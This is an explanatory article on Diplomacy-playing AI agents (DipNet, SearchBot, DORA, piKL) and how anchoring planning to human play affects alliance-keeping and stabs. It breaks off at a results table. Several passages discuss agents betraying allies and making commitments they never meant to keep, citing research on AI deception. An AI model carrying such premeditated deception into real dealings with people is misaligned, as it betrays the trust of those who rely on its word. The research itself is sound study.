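# Human-regularized planning and its effect on alliance and betrayal in Diplomacy agents

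## Alliances and betrayal in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game set in Europe before the First World War. Allan Calhamer completed it in 1954. Players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously. The game has no dice, and nobody gets far without help from a rival, so a good player has to win the cooperation of people who may later betray them. This drew the interest of artificial intelligence researchers. Between 2021 and 2022, a group at Meta AI, with university partners, built Diplodocus, which plays without messages, and Cicero, which negotiates in English. Both programs plan with piKL, a method that penalizes departures from human play, or with a method derived from it. They also make a new plan every turn. Both features are relevant to how the programs treated their allies.

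### The rules, and why a player needs help

Each player controls one of seven powers (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey) and is referred to by its name. Of the map's 75 provinces, 34 are supply centres, and each centre supports one army or fleet. Russia starts with four centres and four units, and the other powers start with three of each. The remaining twelve centres start unoccupied. A player who controls 18 centres wins. The game can also end if the surviving players agree to a draw or when it reaches a fixed turn limit.

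A game year has a spring turn and an autumn turn. In each, the players first talk, usually in pairs, and then secretly write one order for each of their units: hold, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit, or (for fleets) carry an army across water. They then reveal all the orders at once. Centres change hands only after the autumn turn, when players add or remove units to match the number of centres they now control. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), players may say anything in the talks, and no agreement, spoken or written, binds them.

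All units have the same strength, and a province holds only one, so a lone unit cannot dislodge another. The attacker needs support from a second unit, which must be able to move to the target itself and gives up its own move to add its strength to the attack. The stronger side wins, and a tie leaves every unit in place. An enemy can cut the support by attacking the supporting unit from a province other than the target. The supporting unit may belong to another player, and much of the negotiation is about such support.

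Games that end without an outright winner need a scoring rule. The most important one here is sum-of-squares scoring, which Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used for Diplodocus in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. A player's score is their squared centre count divided by the sum of all players' squared counts. If England and Turkey hold 10 centres each, France 8 and Germany 6, the squares are 100, 100, 64 and 36, which add up to 300. England and Turkey score 33.3% each, France 21.3% and Germany 12%.

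In an example position on that map, it is autumn, and England and France are fighting Germany together. A German army is in Belgium, a supply centre, and no other German unit is near enough to support it. England has one fleet next to Belgium in the North Sea and another in the Mid-Atlantic, too far from Belgium to help. France has an army in Picardy, which also borders Belgium. The French port of Brest, also a supply centre, is empty, and England's Mid-Atlantic fleet can reach it.

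If the North Sea fleet attacks alone, the attack fails. With support from the French army in Picardy, it drives the Germans out and England gains a centre. But the English player can also send the other fleet into Brest on the same turn, while the French army is giving support. Players call this a stab, meaning an attack on someone who had reason to expect cooperation. The table shows how both choices play out over a year, assuming, for illustration, that Turkey does not move.

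| Situation | England | Turkey | France | Germany | England's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the turn | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 33.3% |
| England takes Belgium only | 11 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 39.0% |
| England takes Belgium and Brest | 12 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 45.3% |
| One year on, alliance kept, two more German centres taken | 13 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 49.4% |
| One year on, after the stab, France has retaken Brest | 11 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 39.0% |

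Taking Brest would immediately gain England about six points, but it would lose the French support without which its fleet would still be in the North Sea. If the game ended this autumn, betraying France would be worthwhile. The more turns remain, the more future French help is worth, and the harder the choice becomes. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) classed this as a sequential social dilemma, a conflict between individual and common interests that recurs each turn, with everyone able to see what each player did before.

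Experienced players have rules of thumb for when to betray an ally. In *Introduction to Diplomacy*, the game's inventor, Calhamer (1975), advised stabbing only when the attack overwhelms the victim and never for a single unit, so he would have left Brest alone. He recommended attacking in autumn if the stab can capture supply centres immediately, since new units then follow at once. He also recommended agreements that partly enforce themselves, in which two neighbours promise to stay out of the provinces between them. These provinces should preferably have no supply centres, so that a breach captures nothing on the first move and the victim has time to respond. He thought players differed in temperament, with some never breaking an alliance and others keeping theirs until, for example, a third power threatens to win or the ally is foolishly exposed.

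### Alliances without messages

In the no-press variant, players may only submit orders. Alliances still form, because orders are public once revealed and players read them as signals. The clearest friendly signal is a support hold, an order that helps a neighbour's unit stay where it is. It uses up a unit's turn, and the neighbour can see it in the results even if nobody attacked. Supporting a move that the neighbour did not order has no effect on the board, but it suggests the move for a later turn.

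Pulling units back from a shared border is another signal, as is leaving a province between two powers empty. This is risky because the other player may move in. Two players can also send units into the same empty province each turn, so that neither gets in, until one trusts the other enough to stop.

Calhamer told players to watch what others build, because new units show what a power will be able to do and what it probably intends. A Turkey that builds only fleets reassures Russia and Austria, but not Italy.

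Signals sent through orders are ambiguous. A player may offer a support hold as a one-off gesture, and the neighbour may come to rely on it. One of three expert players who reviewed no-press games for Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues observed that signalling friendship to every power conveys nothing.

Researchers can at least count how often players help one another. Paquette and colleagues calculated the share of support orders that went to another power's unit. In human games it was 14.7% without messages and 14.4% with them, so people gave about as much visible help either way, though the ratio does not show whether the help was useful. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) uses a similar measure but divides by all actions instead of support orders, so its percentages are not comparable with these.

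### Attacks on allies, broken agreements and planned breaches

Suppose the English fleet sails into Brest. The orders show only an attack on an ally. If the English player had written to France that the fleet was bound for Spain, the attack also breaks an agreement, because the orders contradict that message.

The English player may have meant the promise about Spain when writing it, and only afterwards noticed that Brest was empty or heard from Turkey that France was planning something. Or the player may have intended to take Brest all along and mentioned Spain to keep the French at ease. *AI Deception* (2023) calls the second case premeditated deception, a commitment that its maker never intended to keep. The paper says honest commitment requires both meaning a promise when making it and later keeping it. An English player who changed plans after writing fails only the second requirement.

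The distinction between attacks on allies, broken agreements and planned breaches matters because each requires different evidence. Anyone with the orders can find attacks on allies. Finding broken agreements requires comparing the orders with the messages and deciding what the messages promised. Showing that a breach was planned requires knowing what the player intended when writing the message. Researchers have to ask a human player about this, but they may be able to inspect the plan a program had at the time.

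*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) points out that a broken commitment can be a lie, but that many lies don't involve breaking one. For example, a player might attack an ally and then falsely claim to have mistyped the order, which is a lie told to cover up the breach. Some top players deceive others without ever writing anything untrue.

### How often people stab and lie

In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) measured attacks on allies in 249 online games containing about 145,000 messages. They identified friends and enemies from the orders alone. Players who supported each other's units counted as friends, while invading the other's territory or supporting the other's enemy counted as hostile.

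Friendships were about five times as likely to turn into enmity as enmities were to turn into friendship. A friendship two seasons old had a 35% probability of ending, while a conflict of the same age had a 7% chance of resolving. For pairs who had helped each other for ten seasons or more, the probability of betrayal was still 23%. The paper gives no time span for these probabilities, so they cannot be converted into rates per turn.

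The same researchers then asked whether victims could have foreseen the betrayal. They used a stricter definition of betrayal, requiring at least two consecutive, reciprocated acts of support spanning three seasons or more, followed by at least two hostile acts. They matched each case with a friendship of similar length that never broke. Eventual betrayers wrote more positively than players in the lasting friendships, and talked less about future plans than their victims did. These differences predicted betrayal only weakly, as a classifier trained on them reached 57% accuracy, against 52% for chance.

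None of these figures involves a promise. The main source on deliberate lies is *It Takes Two to Lie*, by Peskov and colleagues (2020), who collected twelve games in which players marked whether each message they wrote contained a lie. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) classifies those lies and finds that lies about moves make up fewer than 1.7% of all messages. Lies in general are more common, with 80 in the paper's evaluation sample of 1,000 messages.

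Many messages are greetings or chat and promise nothing, so 1.7% is not the share of promises that people make in bad faith. The same paper also uses 344 messages whose negotiating content experts had annotated, and 59 of those, about one in six, were lies. These messages were training data, not a random sample, so they too give only a rough idea of how often people make promises in bad faith.

People often stab their allies but seldom lie about their moves. These findings are compatible because an alliance can involve dozens of messages, and a stab requires at most one of them to be false. A player who changes plans after writing, or stops sending messages, can stab an ally without lying.

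### What a program learns from such games

The programs' designers trained them on records of human games, and a few terms from machine learning are needed to follow what happened next.

A policy is a probability distribution over the actions a player may take in a given position. An action in Diplomacy is a full set of orders, one per unit. Each unit has about 26 valid orders on average, so a player with five units has about 12 million possible actions.

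A value function is a learned estimate of each player's expected final score from a position. It has to account for everything after the current turn, including how former allies will behave. If France is likely to hit back just after England takes Brest, a good value function should give England less than the 45.3% that the centre counts imply.

Behavioural cloning trains a model to predict the moves that humans made in recorded games. The resulting policy plays roughly as people do, blunders included. In self-play, a program instead learns by playing many games against copies of itself. In balanced two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, certain self-play methods arrive at a policy that no opponent can beat on average. That guarantee does not extend to games that involve cooperation. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*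 (2022) that the copies may settle on ways of working together that clash with human norms and expectations, and that more computing power does not fix this.

One remedy is to let a program improve on human play but penalize it for straying too far from it. The difference between the two policies is usually measured by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For a program's policy π and a human policy τ, this is the sum, over all actions *a*, of π(*a*) × ln(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)). It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows quickly when π favours actions that are rare under τ.

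In a position with only two actions, supporting an ally or stabbing, humans might support 80% of the time and stab 20%. For a program that does each half the time, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223. For a program that always stabs, it is ln(1/0.2), or about 1.61.

The divergence depends heavily on the 20% human stab rate. Always stabbing would give a divergence of 4.61 if humans in this position stabbed only once in a hundred games, but 0.69 if they stabbed half the time. A model that imitates humans also imitates their stabs, which are common in the games it learns from. A penalty for departing from human play therefore falls mostly on stabs that few people would have tried, rather than on betrayal in general.

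## 2019–2021: imitation and self-play produced poor allies

### DipNet learns from human games

Until 2019, the best Diplomacy programs followed handwritten rules. That year, Paquette and colleagues built DipNet, a neural network trained by behavioural cloning on about 156,000 human games. It takes the board and the previous turn's orders as input and produces one order at a time. Given the player's actual orders for the preceding units, it predicted the next unit's order correctly 61% of the time. It predicted a player's complete set of orders correctly 23.5% of the time.

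The researchers tested DipNet in games where one program played one power and copies of another program played the other six. One DipNet won 28.9% of games against six copies of Albert, the strongest rule-based program, while one Albert won 5.8% against six DipNets. Later papers use the same one-against-six format but usually report average scores, where a player as strong as the others would get one seventh, or 14.3%.

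Paquette and colleagues then tried to improve DipNet through self-play. Half the reward depended on the final result and half on each centre gained or lost along the way. The new version was no stronger on their rating scale, and it was a worse partner. They measured this by counting support orders for other powers and checking which were effective, meaning the attack or defence would have failed without them. The last column of the table multiplies the first two.

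| Games among | Support orders that helped another power's unit | Share of those that were effective | Effective help per 1,000 support orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% | 11 |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% | 8 |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% | 5 |

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), Jacob, Wu and colleagues later called this a breakdown in cooperation. Paquette and colleagues noted that simple reinforcement learning also fails to learn cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The reward may have worsened the problem, since capturing an ally's centre earned the same immediate point as capturing an enemy's.

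### Best response policy iteration

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, a 2020 DeepMind paper, got better results from self-play. Its method starts from a network that imitates humans. In each position, the program samples some candidate actions for a player and several combinations of actions that the other six might take. It uses the value function to score every candidate against the same combinations, then plays the best one. After many games, the researchers train new policy and value networks on the results and repeat the process. Always responding to the latest policy can make the policies cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so some versions respond to a mixture of all the earlier policies.

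The strongest version scored 19.4% against six DipNets, while one DipNet scored 0.8% against six copies of it. But neighbouring powers were at peace less often in its games than in games among imitation agents. The new agents also supported other powers' holds less often and their attacks more often. They apparently still cooperated against third parties but did less to reassure their neighbours.

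The researchers also varied which network supplied the candidate actions, and found that human-like candidates helped against human-like opponents but hurt against other self-play agents. Against six DipNets, agents averaged 25.5% when the original human-imitating network supplied all the candidates and 13.7%, slightly below an even one-seventh share, when the newest network did. Against other self-play agents, they averaged 9.3% with the human-like candidates and 14.4% with the newest network's.

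### SearchBot plans one turn ahead

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, added planning during the game itself. Their agent, SearchBot, uses one-turn lookahead, which treats the current turn as a game of its own. Diplodocus and Cicero later used versions of the same procedure. In SearchBot it works as follows:

1. A policy trained on human games proposes plausible actions for all seven players. SearchBot usually keeps the five most probable actions per unit, so a player with five units gets 25 candidates.
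2. To score a combination of actions, the program works out the resulting position. It then simulates two or three more turns in which everyone follows the human-like policy, and applies the value function to the position at the end.
3. The program simulates the current turn hundreds or thousands of times. In each iteration, every player draws an action from their current policy. The program then shifts each policy towards the actions that would have scored better against what the others drew.
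4. SearchBot draws its real orders from its own policy in the last iteration.
5. After all the players reveal their orders, the program starts again from the new position. It carries no plan over.

Two rules for the shift in step 3 matter here. One is hedge, which Bakhtin and colleagues write in the 2022 Diplodocus paper as

πₜ(*a*) ∝ exp(Qₜ₋₁(*a*) / κₜ₋₁)

Here πₜ(*a*) is the probability of action *a* in iteration *t*. Qₜ₋₁(*a*) is the average score *a* would have earned against the actions sampled for the other players so far. The temperature κ falls over the iterations, which makes the policy more sensitive to small differences in score. The sign ∝ means the program rescales the results so the probabilities add up to 1.

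SearchBot uses the other rule, regret matching. For each action, it keeps a running total, called the action's regret, of how much more that action would have scored than the policy did. The next policy gives each action with positive regret a probability proportional to that regret, and gives the rest zero. If no action has positive regret, all get equal probability.

The earlier position, in which England wants French help to take Belgium, shows how these rules affect an alliance. Suppose each player has two candidate actions and, for illustration, the value function scores only the centre counts at the end of the turn.

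| | France supports the attack on Belgium | France moves the army back to Brest |
|---|---|---|
| England attacks Belgium only | England 39.0%, France 20.6% | England 33.3%, France 21.3% |
| England also sends a fleet to Brest | England 45.3%, France 15.4% | England 33.3%, France 21.3% |

If France has sampled each action half the time so far, England averages 36.2% from attacking Belgium only and 39.3% from going for Brest as well. Hedge makes England stab with a probability of 58% when κ is 0.1 and 96% when κ is 0.01. As England stabs more often in the simulation, France's average from supporting falls towards 15.4% and its policy shifts to guarding Brest, so the alliance ends before either player has submitted an order.

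A learned value function would give different numbers, but this alliance would survive the procedure only if the function rated the position after a kept alliance higher for both players. The lookahead cannot discourage betrayal, because the simulated players make no strategic choices after the current turn.

SearchBot was a strong player. It averaged 26.6% in 116 anonymous games on the website webDiplomacy, where it ranked 17th of 901 no-press players. When two leading human players each played alone against six copies of a program, they averaged 39.1% against DipNet and 5.7% against SearchBot.

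SearchBot was less reliable as an ally. Gray and colleagues noticed that when one power was about to win unless the others united, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the players it needed. They confirmed that this happened in some positions because none of the sampled actions could have prevented the loss. They also suspected that the network had seen too few endgames. Another possible cause was that the network's inputs covered only the board and the latest orders, which was too little to predict how people respond to being attacked.

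Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed seven of the games. He was impressed that SearchBot, playing Russia, signalled an alliance to Turkey, but it then built a fleet in Sevastopol that tipped off the Turkish player. He gave it three out of ten for its play as Italy, when it attacked Austria, stopped, and attacked again. As France, it kept fighting Germany until another power won, which he attributed to greed. He gave a win as England ten out of ten. His comments cover a few interesting games, so they don't show how often SearchBot let allies down.

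The paper also gives the results of one first-turn search, which show how far lookahead can move from human habits. In the human-like policy, Turkey's most common opening sends the army in Smyrna to Constantinople and has a probability of 62%. The same opening with that army sent instead to Armenia, next to the Russian centre of Sevastopol, has a probability of 25%. After 512 iterations of search, the probabilities were 3% and 83%. The estimated scores of the two openings were 12.8% and 13.8%, so a gain of one percentage point was enough to replace the usual opening with one more threatening to Russia.

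Jacob and colleagues point out that SearchBot and best response policy iteration both use human play to narrow down the actions, but neither penalizes unusual choices among those that remain.

### Why good self-play can produce bad partners

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In two-player zero-sum games, where self-play has a guarantee, an equilibrium policy is safe against any opponent. One side's gain is the other's loss, so an opponent could hurt the player only by doing better themselves, which no change of policy allows at equilibrium. Equilibria in these games are also interchangeable, so two programs that learn different ones can play each other and each still get its expected score.

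Neither property holds in seven-player Diplomacy. An ally who fails to send the expected support may hurt both players. Hedge and regret matching also have weaker guarantees in such games. Their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would have gained on average by switching to one fixed action throughout. That condition covers only play with the partners present in the simulation, so it doesn't show how the policy will do with others.

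A small coordination game shows the problem. England and France each have a unit next to Belgium, which a lone German army holds. Each can attack Belgium or support the other's attack. In this game, the player who takes Belgium gets 2 points, the supporter gets 1 for weakening Germany, and both get 0 if the attack fails.

| | France attacks | France supports |
|---|---|---|
| England attacks | 0, 0 | England 2, France 1 |
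| England supports | England 1, France 2 | 0, 0 |

One self-play run might settle on England attacking Belgium with French support, and another on France attacking with English support. Both are equilibria, and each program takes Belgium whenever it plays with copies of itself. If the first program plays England and the second plays France, both attack with equal strength and neither takes Belgium. If they swap countries, both offer support and neither moves. Each program is playing perfectly by the standards of its own training, so more self-play would give neither an incentive to change.

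Randomizing doesn't solve the problem. In the only other equilibrium, each player attacks two-thirds of the time and averages two-thirds of a point, less than the supporter gets under either convention.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument about the full game. A support order has to match the move it is meant to help, so allies must agree on who attacks, who supports and where. Without messages, they have to rely on shared expectations. A program that starts from random play will develop its own expectations instead of learning those of human players from their games.

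Gray and colleagues had checked for a similar problem within single turns. They ran SearchBot's search several times independently and found that the resulting policies were compatible. But all those runs used the same human-trained policy and value function, which may have steered them towards the same conventions.

### DORA learns without human games

The 2021 paper tested what happens without that common starting point by training an agent, DORA, from random networks. On every turn of self-play, DORA runs a one-turn lookahead search with regret matching. Its value function learns to predict the expected scores from this search, and its policy network learns to propose the actions the search favoured.

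A policy network may never propose a rare but decisive action. In one position, only two of Austria's more than four million possible actions would dislodge a French army. DORA therefore also tries local changes to its best actions and adds the most promising results to its candidates, a technique based on the double oracle method. The learning process without this step is called deep Nash value iteration (DNVI).

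Bakhtin and colleagues first tried DORA on a two-player, zero-sum version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Five leading players of this version, including the top-ranked one, played 26 games against it. DORA won all 13 as Austria and averaged 73% as France, which is the harder side. Its overall average was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck in its random choices, which they called superhuman. DORA had mastered the tactics without seeing a human game, although a program that they trained specifically to exploit it won more than 85% of games against it.

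In the seven-player game, an agent's score depended on which other agents were playing. The table gives the average score of one agent against six copies of another. HumanDNVI-NPU is a version that started from human data.

| One agent | Against six DipNets | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | 3.2% and 7.5% (separately trained DORAs) |
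| HumanDNVI-NPU | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

Six copies of DORA easily beat any other agent in the seventh seat, but a single DORA playing against six SearchBots scored below the 14.3% expected of an equally strong player. Against six DipNets, a single DORA did about as well as a network of the same design trained only by imitation, which scored 23.4% without planning.

The most telling result comes from two versions of DORA trained with the same method but different random seeds. Each version scored far below 14.3% when it played alone against six copies of the other. A difference in strength cannot explain both results, because the stronger version should have done well against copies of the weaker one. The two runs had apparently settled on different conventions, but the scores don't show which ones. The paper does not report a count of DORA's support orders, so the evidence that cooperation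 in particular failed is indirect.

### Starting from human data

For HumanDNVI-NPU, the researchers started with policy and value networks trained on human games and then applied DNVI. NPU stands for "no proposal update", meaning that only the original human-like policy proposed actions in the training games. Training updated the value function and also produced a new policy network, which the program used only after training.

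This version, HumanDNVI-NPU, scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, more than three times DORA's score. When the researchers let the proposals change during training, the best score they reported was 20.5%. Longer training also lowered HumanDNVI-NPU's score, from 36.3% after 50,000 updates to 28.4% after 300,000. The agent did badly among DORAs, and DORA did badly among copies of HumanDNVI-NPU, so the human start had made the agent a better partner for human-like players but not a good partner in general.

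Even this version did not play much like a person. Jacob and colleagues found that it predicted only 37.8% of the orders in a set of human games, while DORA predicted 29.1%. Against human opponents in 2022, DORA averaged a score of 13%, slightly below the one-seventh share that equally skilled players would average.

Freezing the proposals kept many unfamiliar actions out of the training games. But the search chose among the candidates only by estimated score, so it could choose an action that people play once in a hundred games as readily as the one they play most.

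## December 2021: piKL, planning with a penalty for leaving human play

Jacob and colleagues' method, piKL, penalizes a player for departing from human play, so an unusual action is worth choosing only if its extra score outweighs the penalty. When choosing among candidate actions, SearchBot and HumanDNVI-NPU had ignored how often people played each one.

### A penalty on every player

The method starts with a policy τ that a network has learned from human games by behavioural cloning. This is the anchor policy. Each player *i* in the search then tries to maximize

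Uᵢ(π) = uᵢ(π) − λᵢ × KL(πᵢ‖τᵢ)

Here uᵢ(π) is the player's expected score when everyone follows the policies in π, and KL(πᵢ‖τᵢ) is the divergence of the player's own policy from its anchor. The anchor strength λ sets the weight of the penalty for that divergence. When λ is zero, the player maximizes expected score alone. As λ goes to infinity, the penalty for even a small departure outweighs any possible gain in score, so the player's policy approaches the anchor.

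The penalty applies to all seven simulated players, and in the Diplomacy experiments they shared one λ. A program playing England therefore expects France to follow human habits, blunders included, except where France has enough to gain by departing from them. SearchBot instead assumed that France would make the most profitable reply.

To find such policies, Jacob and colleagues modified hedge. In the notation that Bakhtin and colleagues later used in the Diplodocus paper, the new rule, piKL-hedge, is

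πₜ(*a*) ∝ exp((Qₜ₋₁(*a*) + λ ln τ(*a*)) / (κₜ₋₁ + λ))

As before, Q is the action's average score so far and κ is the falling temperature. When λ is zero, the rule is plain hedge. When λ is very large, Q and κ become negligible, leaving exp(ln τ(*a*)), which equals τ(*a*).

The rest of the search resembles SearchBot's one-turn lookahead, with up to 30 candidate actions per player and 512 iterations. But the program draws its actual orders from the average of its policies over all iterations, not from the policy of the last iteration.

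### What the policies converge to

Jacob and colleagues proved that each player's regret, measured in penalized score, grows only with the logarithm of the number of iterations, so the average regret per iteration goes to zero. In a seven-player game, hedge gives the same kind of guarantee for scores without the penalty.

The results are stronger for two-player zero-sum games, a class that excludes Diplomacy. In these games, the average policies approach a Nash equilibrium of the penalized game, which is also an approximate equilibrium of the original game. A player could gain at most λ × ln(1/τ) by deviating, where τ is the anchor's probability for its rarest action. If that probability is 5%, the limit is 0.30 at λ = 0.1 and 0.003 at λ = 0.001. Bakhtin and colleagues later proved that the policies themselves also converge in these games, not only their averages.

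piKL also guarantees that, after many iterations, the divergence of a player's average policy from the anchor is at most D/λ, where D is an upper bound on the score. This limit is loose: with D = 1 and λ = 0.1, it allows a divergence of 10, so a program could always play an action that people choose once in 22,000 times.

The divergence has a tighter limit when the other players' policies are fixed. Copying the anchor incurs no penalty, so an optimal player departs from it only if the extra score is at least as large as the penalty, which is λ times the divergence. The divergence therefore cannot exceed the extra score divided by λ. If no departure can raise the score by more than 0.03, the divergence at λ = 0.1 is at most 0.3.

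The anchor doesn't have to come from human data. If it gives every action the same probability, piKL-hedge converges towards a quantal response equilibrium, an economic model of fallible players who choose an action less often the worse it is for them. Jacob and colleagues describe their method as a generalization of this model that also accounts for which actions people are likely to choose.

### How extra score changes the odds

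Suppose the other players' policies have settled, so that each action *a* has a fixed expected score Q(*a*). The player wants the policy that maximizes

Σ π(*a*)Q(*a*) − λ Σ π(*a*) ln(π(*a*)/τ(*a*))

Moving a tiny amount of probability from action *b* to action *a* changes this total, per unit moved, by

Q(*a*) − Q(*b*) − λ[ln(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)) − ln(π(*b*)/τ(*b*))]

At the best policy, no such move helps in either direction, so the expression is zero for every pair of actions. This means that Q(*a*) − λ ln(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)) has the same value for all of them. Solving for π(*a*) gives

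π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) × exp(Q(*a*)/λ)

The piKL-hedge rule approaches the same formula as κ falls to zero. With the researchers' settings, κ after 512 iterations is about 1.3% of the standard deviation of the player's score. If that deviation were ten percentage points, κ would be 0.0013, which is negligible compared with a λ of 0.1 but not with a λ of 0.001. The formula is therefore only approximate at the lowest anchor strengths.

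To compare two actions, divide the formula for one by the formula for the other:

π(*a*)/π(*b*) = τ(*a*)/τ(*b*) × exp((Q(*a*) − Q(*b*))/λ)

The first factor is the odds among human players, and the second depends only on the difference in score. If *a* scores λ more than *b*, its odds are e (about 2.7) times the human odds, so λ is in the same units as the score. At λ = 0.1, *a* must score ten percentage points more than *b* to multiply its odds by e, while at λ = 0.001 a tenth of a percentage point is enough.

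Bakhtin and colleagues point out that this exponential link between an action's value and its likelihood is an assumption. People may not all respond to a gain in the same way, and DiL-piKL later replaced the single λ with a distribution.

### A stab at three anchor strengths

In an invented position, a player can keep an alliance or stab the ally. The anchor gives these actions probabilities of 95% and 5%, and the stab is worth 0.03, or three percentage points, more expected score. At λ = 0.01, the odds of the stab are

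0.05/0.95 × exp(0.03/0.01) = 0.0526 × 20.1 = 1.06

so its probability is 1.06/2.06, or about 51%. The table gives the results for other values of λ.

| λ | Factor by which the gain multiplies the odds | Probability of the stab |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.35 | 7% |
| 0.01 | 20.1 | 51% |
| 0.001 | About 10¹³ | Almost 100% |

At λ = 0.01, the player mixes the two actions because neither extreme does as well after the penalty. Copying the anchor gains an average of 0.15 points, which is 5% of three points, with no penalty. Always stabbing gains three points, but its divergence is ln 20, or about 3.0, so the penalty cancels nearly all of the gain. Stabbing 51% of the time gains 1.54 points with a penalty of 0.87, for a net gain of 0.67.

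These probabilities apply to a single turn, and the program chooses again each turn. If it faced the same choice ten turns in a row, a 7% chance each time would give about a 50% chance of at least one stab. The anchor's 5% would give 40%.

The stab becomes as likely as keeping the alliance when

τ(stab) × exp(Q(stab)/λ) = τ(keep) × exp(Q(keep)/λ)

Taking logarithms gives the break-even gain, the extra score at which the player is equally likely to do either:

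Q(stab) − Q(keep) = λ × ln(τ(keep)/τ(stab))

The next table gives this gain in percentage points of score.

| How often people stab in the position | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46 | 4.6 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 29 | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 14 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | −8.5 | −0.85 | −0.08 |

The less often people make a particular stab, the larger the payoff the program needs to make it. Where most people would stab, the break-even gain is negative, so the program may stab more often than not even if this lowers its score somewhat. In no-press play, the anchor predicts how often people stab without using messages, whereas Cicero's anchor also depends on the dialogue.

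The required payoff also rises slowly as stabs become rarer in human play, by about 2.3 × λ for each tenfold drop in frequency. At λ = 0.001, even a stab that people make once in 10,000 such positions requires a gain of less than one percentage point.

For example, when SearchBot searched for an opening for Turkey, it estimated that threatening Russia would score one percentage point higher than the usual opening. If these were the only two options, the human-like policy would pick the threat 29% of the time. With the score estimates held fixed, piKL would pick it 31% of the time at λ = 0.1, 52% at 0.01 and almost always at 0.001.

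### What the penalty does to the simulated ally

These calculations keep the ally's behaviour fixed, but in the search the ally adapts too. That is how hedge ended the alliance between England and France in the earlier position with Belgium and Brest.

We can apply piKL to the same position. We assume, again for illustration, that people playing England stab 5% of the time and people playing France withhold support and guard Brest 5% of the time. The scores are the same as in the earlier example and count only the centres at the end of the turn. The table shows the probabilities at which neither player can improve their penalized score by changing their own policy.

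| λ | England attacks Brest | France guards Brest | Both keep the alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 6% | 86% |
| 0.01 | 47% | 55% | 24% |
| 0.001 | 5% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

At λ = 0.1, the alliance mostly survives. England has a reason to stab, since taking Brest is worth more than six points if France helps with Belgium, but the gain is too small to move England far from human play. France also stays close to its anchor and has little to fear because England rarely stabs, and these two effects reinforce each other.

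At λ = 0.01, in the last row, the alliance breaks down. France now almost always stays at home, so both of England's actions score the same and England's choice follows the anchor, which brings stabbing back down to only 5%. France would stay at home even if England never stabbed, because guarding Brest scores 0.7 points more than supporting the attack. At this λ, that difference outweighs the human habit of helping.

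A learned value function might give a kept alliance a higher value than the centre counts used here, but the example still shows how an anchor can preserve cooperation that lookahead alone would end. People may decline to stab because they expect retaliation several turns later. The program doesn't have to predict that retaliation if the human policy already makes the stab unlikely.

### Chess, Go and Hanabi

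Jacob and colleagues also tested anchored planning in chess and Go. Many strong programs for these games use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores sequences of moves and concentrates on promising ones. This search already behaves approximately as if it had a KL penalty, so adding a human-trained policy makes it an anchored planner. With 50 simulations per move, it raised the accuracy of predicting human moves from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated 1900–1999, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. The same settings won about 88% of games against the human-trained policies without search. In chess, accuracy improved more for stronger players and slower games, which fits the idea that these players plan more. KataGo, an open-source Go program, has since used the same formula. For play that is human in style but stronger than imitation, its documentation recommends multiplying each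 move's human probability by exp(utility/0.5), and the corresponding setting has "PiklLambda" in its name.

The researchers tested cooperation between partners in Hanabi, a card game whose players share a single score of up to 25. Players cannot see their own cards, so they rely on conventions about what a hint means. An imitation policy averaged 8.8 points when playing with itself. The researchers then added planning that assumed the partner would follow that policy, and tested it with one player planning and with both.

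| Planning | One player plans | Both players plan |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 20.6 | 20.2 |
| λ = 0.5 | 21.2 | 23.1 |

When both players planned, each wrongly assumed that the other would follow the imitation policy. Without a penalty, two planners did slightly worse than one. With the penalty they did better, and Jacob and colleagues suggest this was because each stayed close enough to the play its partner expected. They also looked at some of the games and found that the anchored program avoided many blunders while keeping human-like signalling conventions.

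The Hanabi games are the paper's most direct evidence that anchoring helps partners coordinate. But Hanabi players win or lose together, so they have no reason to betray each other, and the program's partners were not people.

### The Diplomacy experiments

For no-press Diplomacy, the researchers compared piKL-hedge at five values of λ with search that used hedge or regret matching without the penalty. All the agents used the same imitation and value networks. The researchers had trained the value network to predict how a position would look after several more turns of human-like play, so the agents did not have to simulate those turns during a game.

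The researchers measured resemblance to people by checking how often an agent's most probable order for a unit matched the human's order in 226 games held back from training. They measured strength by playing one agent against six copies of the imitation policy, over 700 games for each agent. In a separate test, they filled all seven seats at random from a pool of eight programs that included DipNet, SearchBot, the imitation policy and regret matching. Each version of the pool also contained either piKL-hedge at one value of λ or hedge.

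| Agent | Average score against six imitation policies | Average score in the mixed pool |
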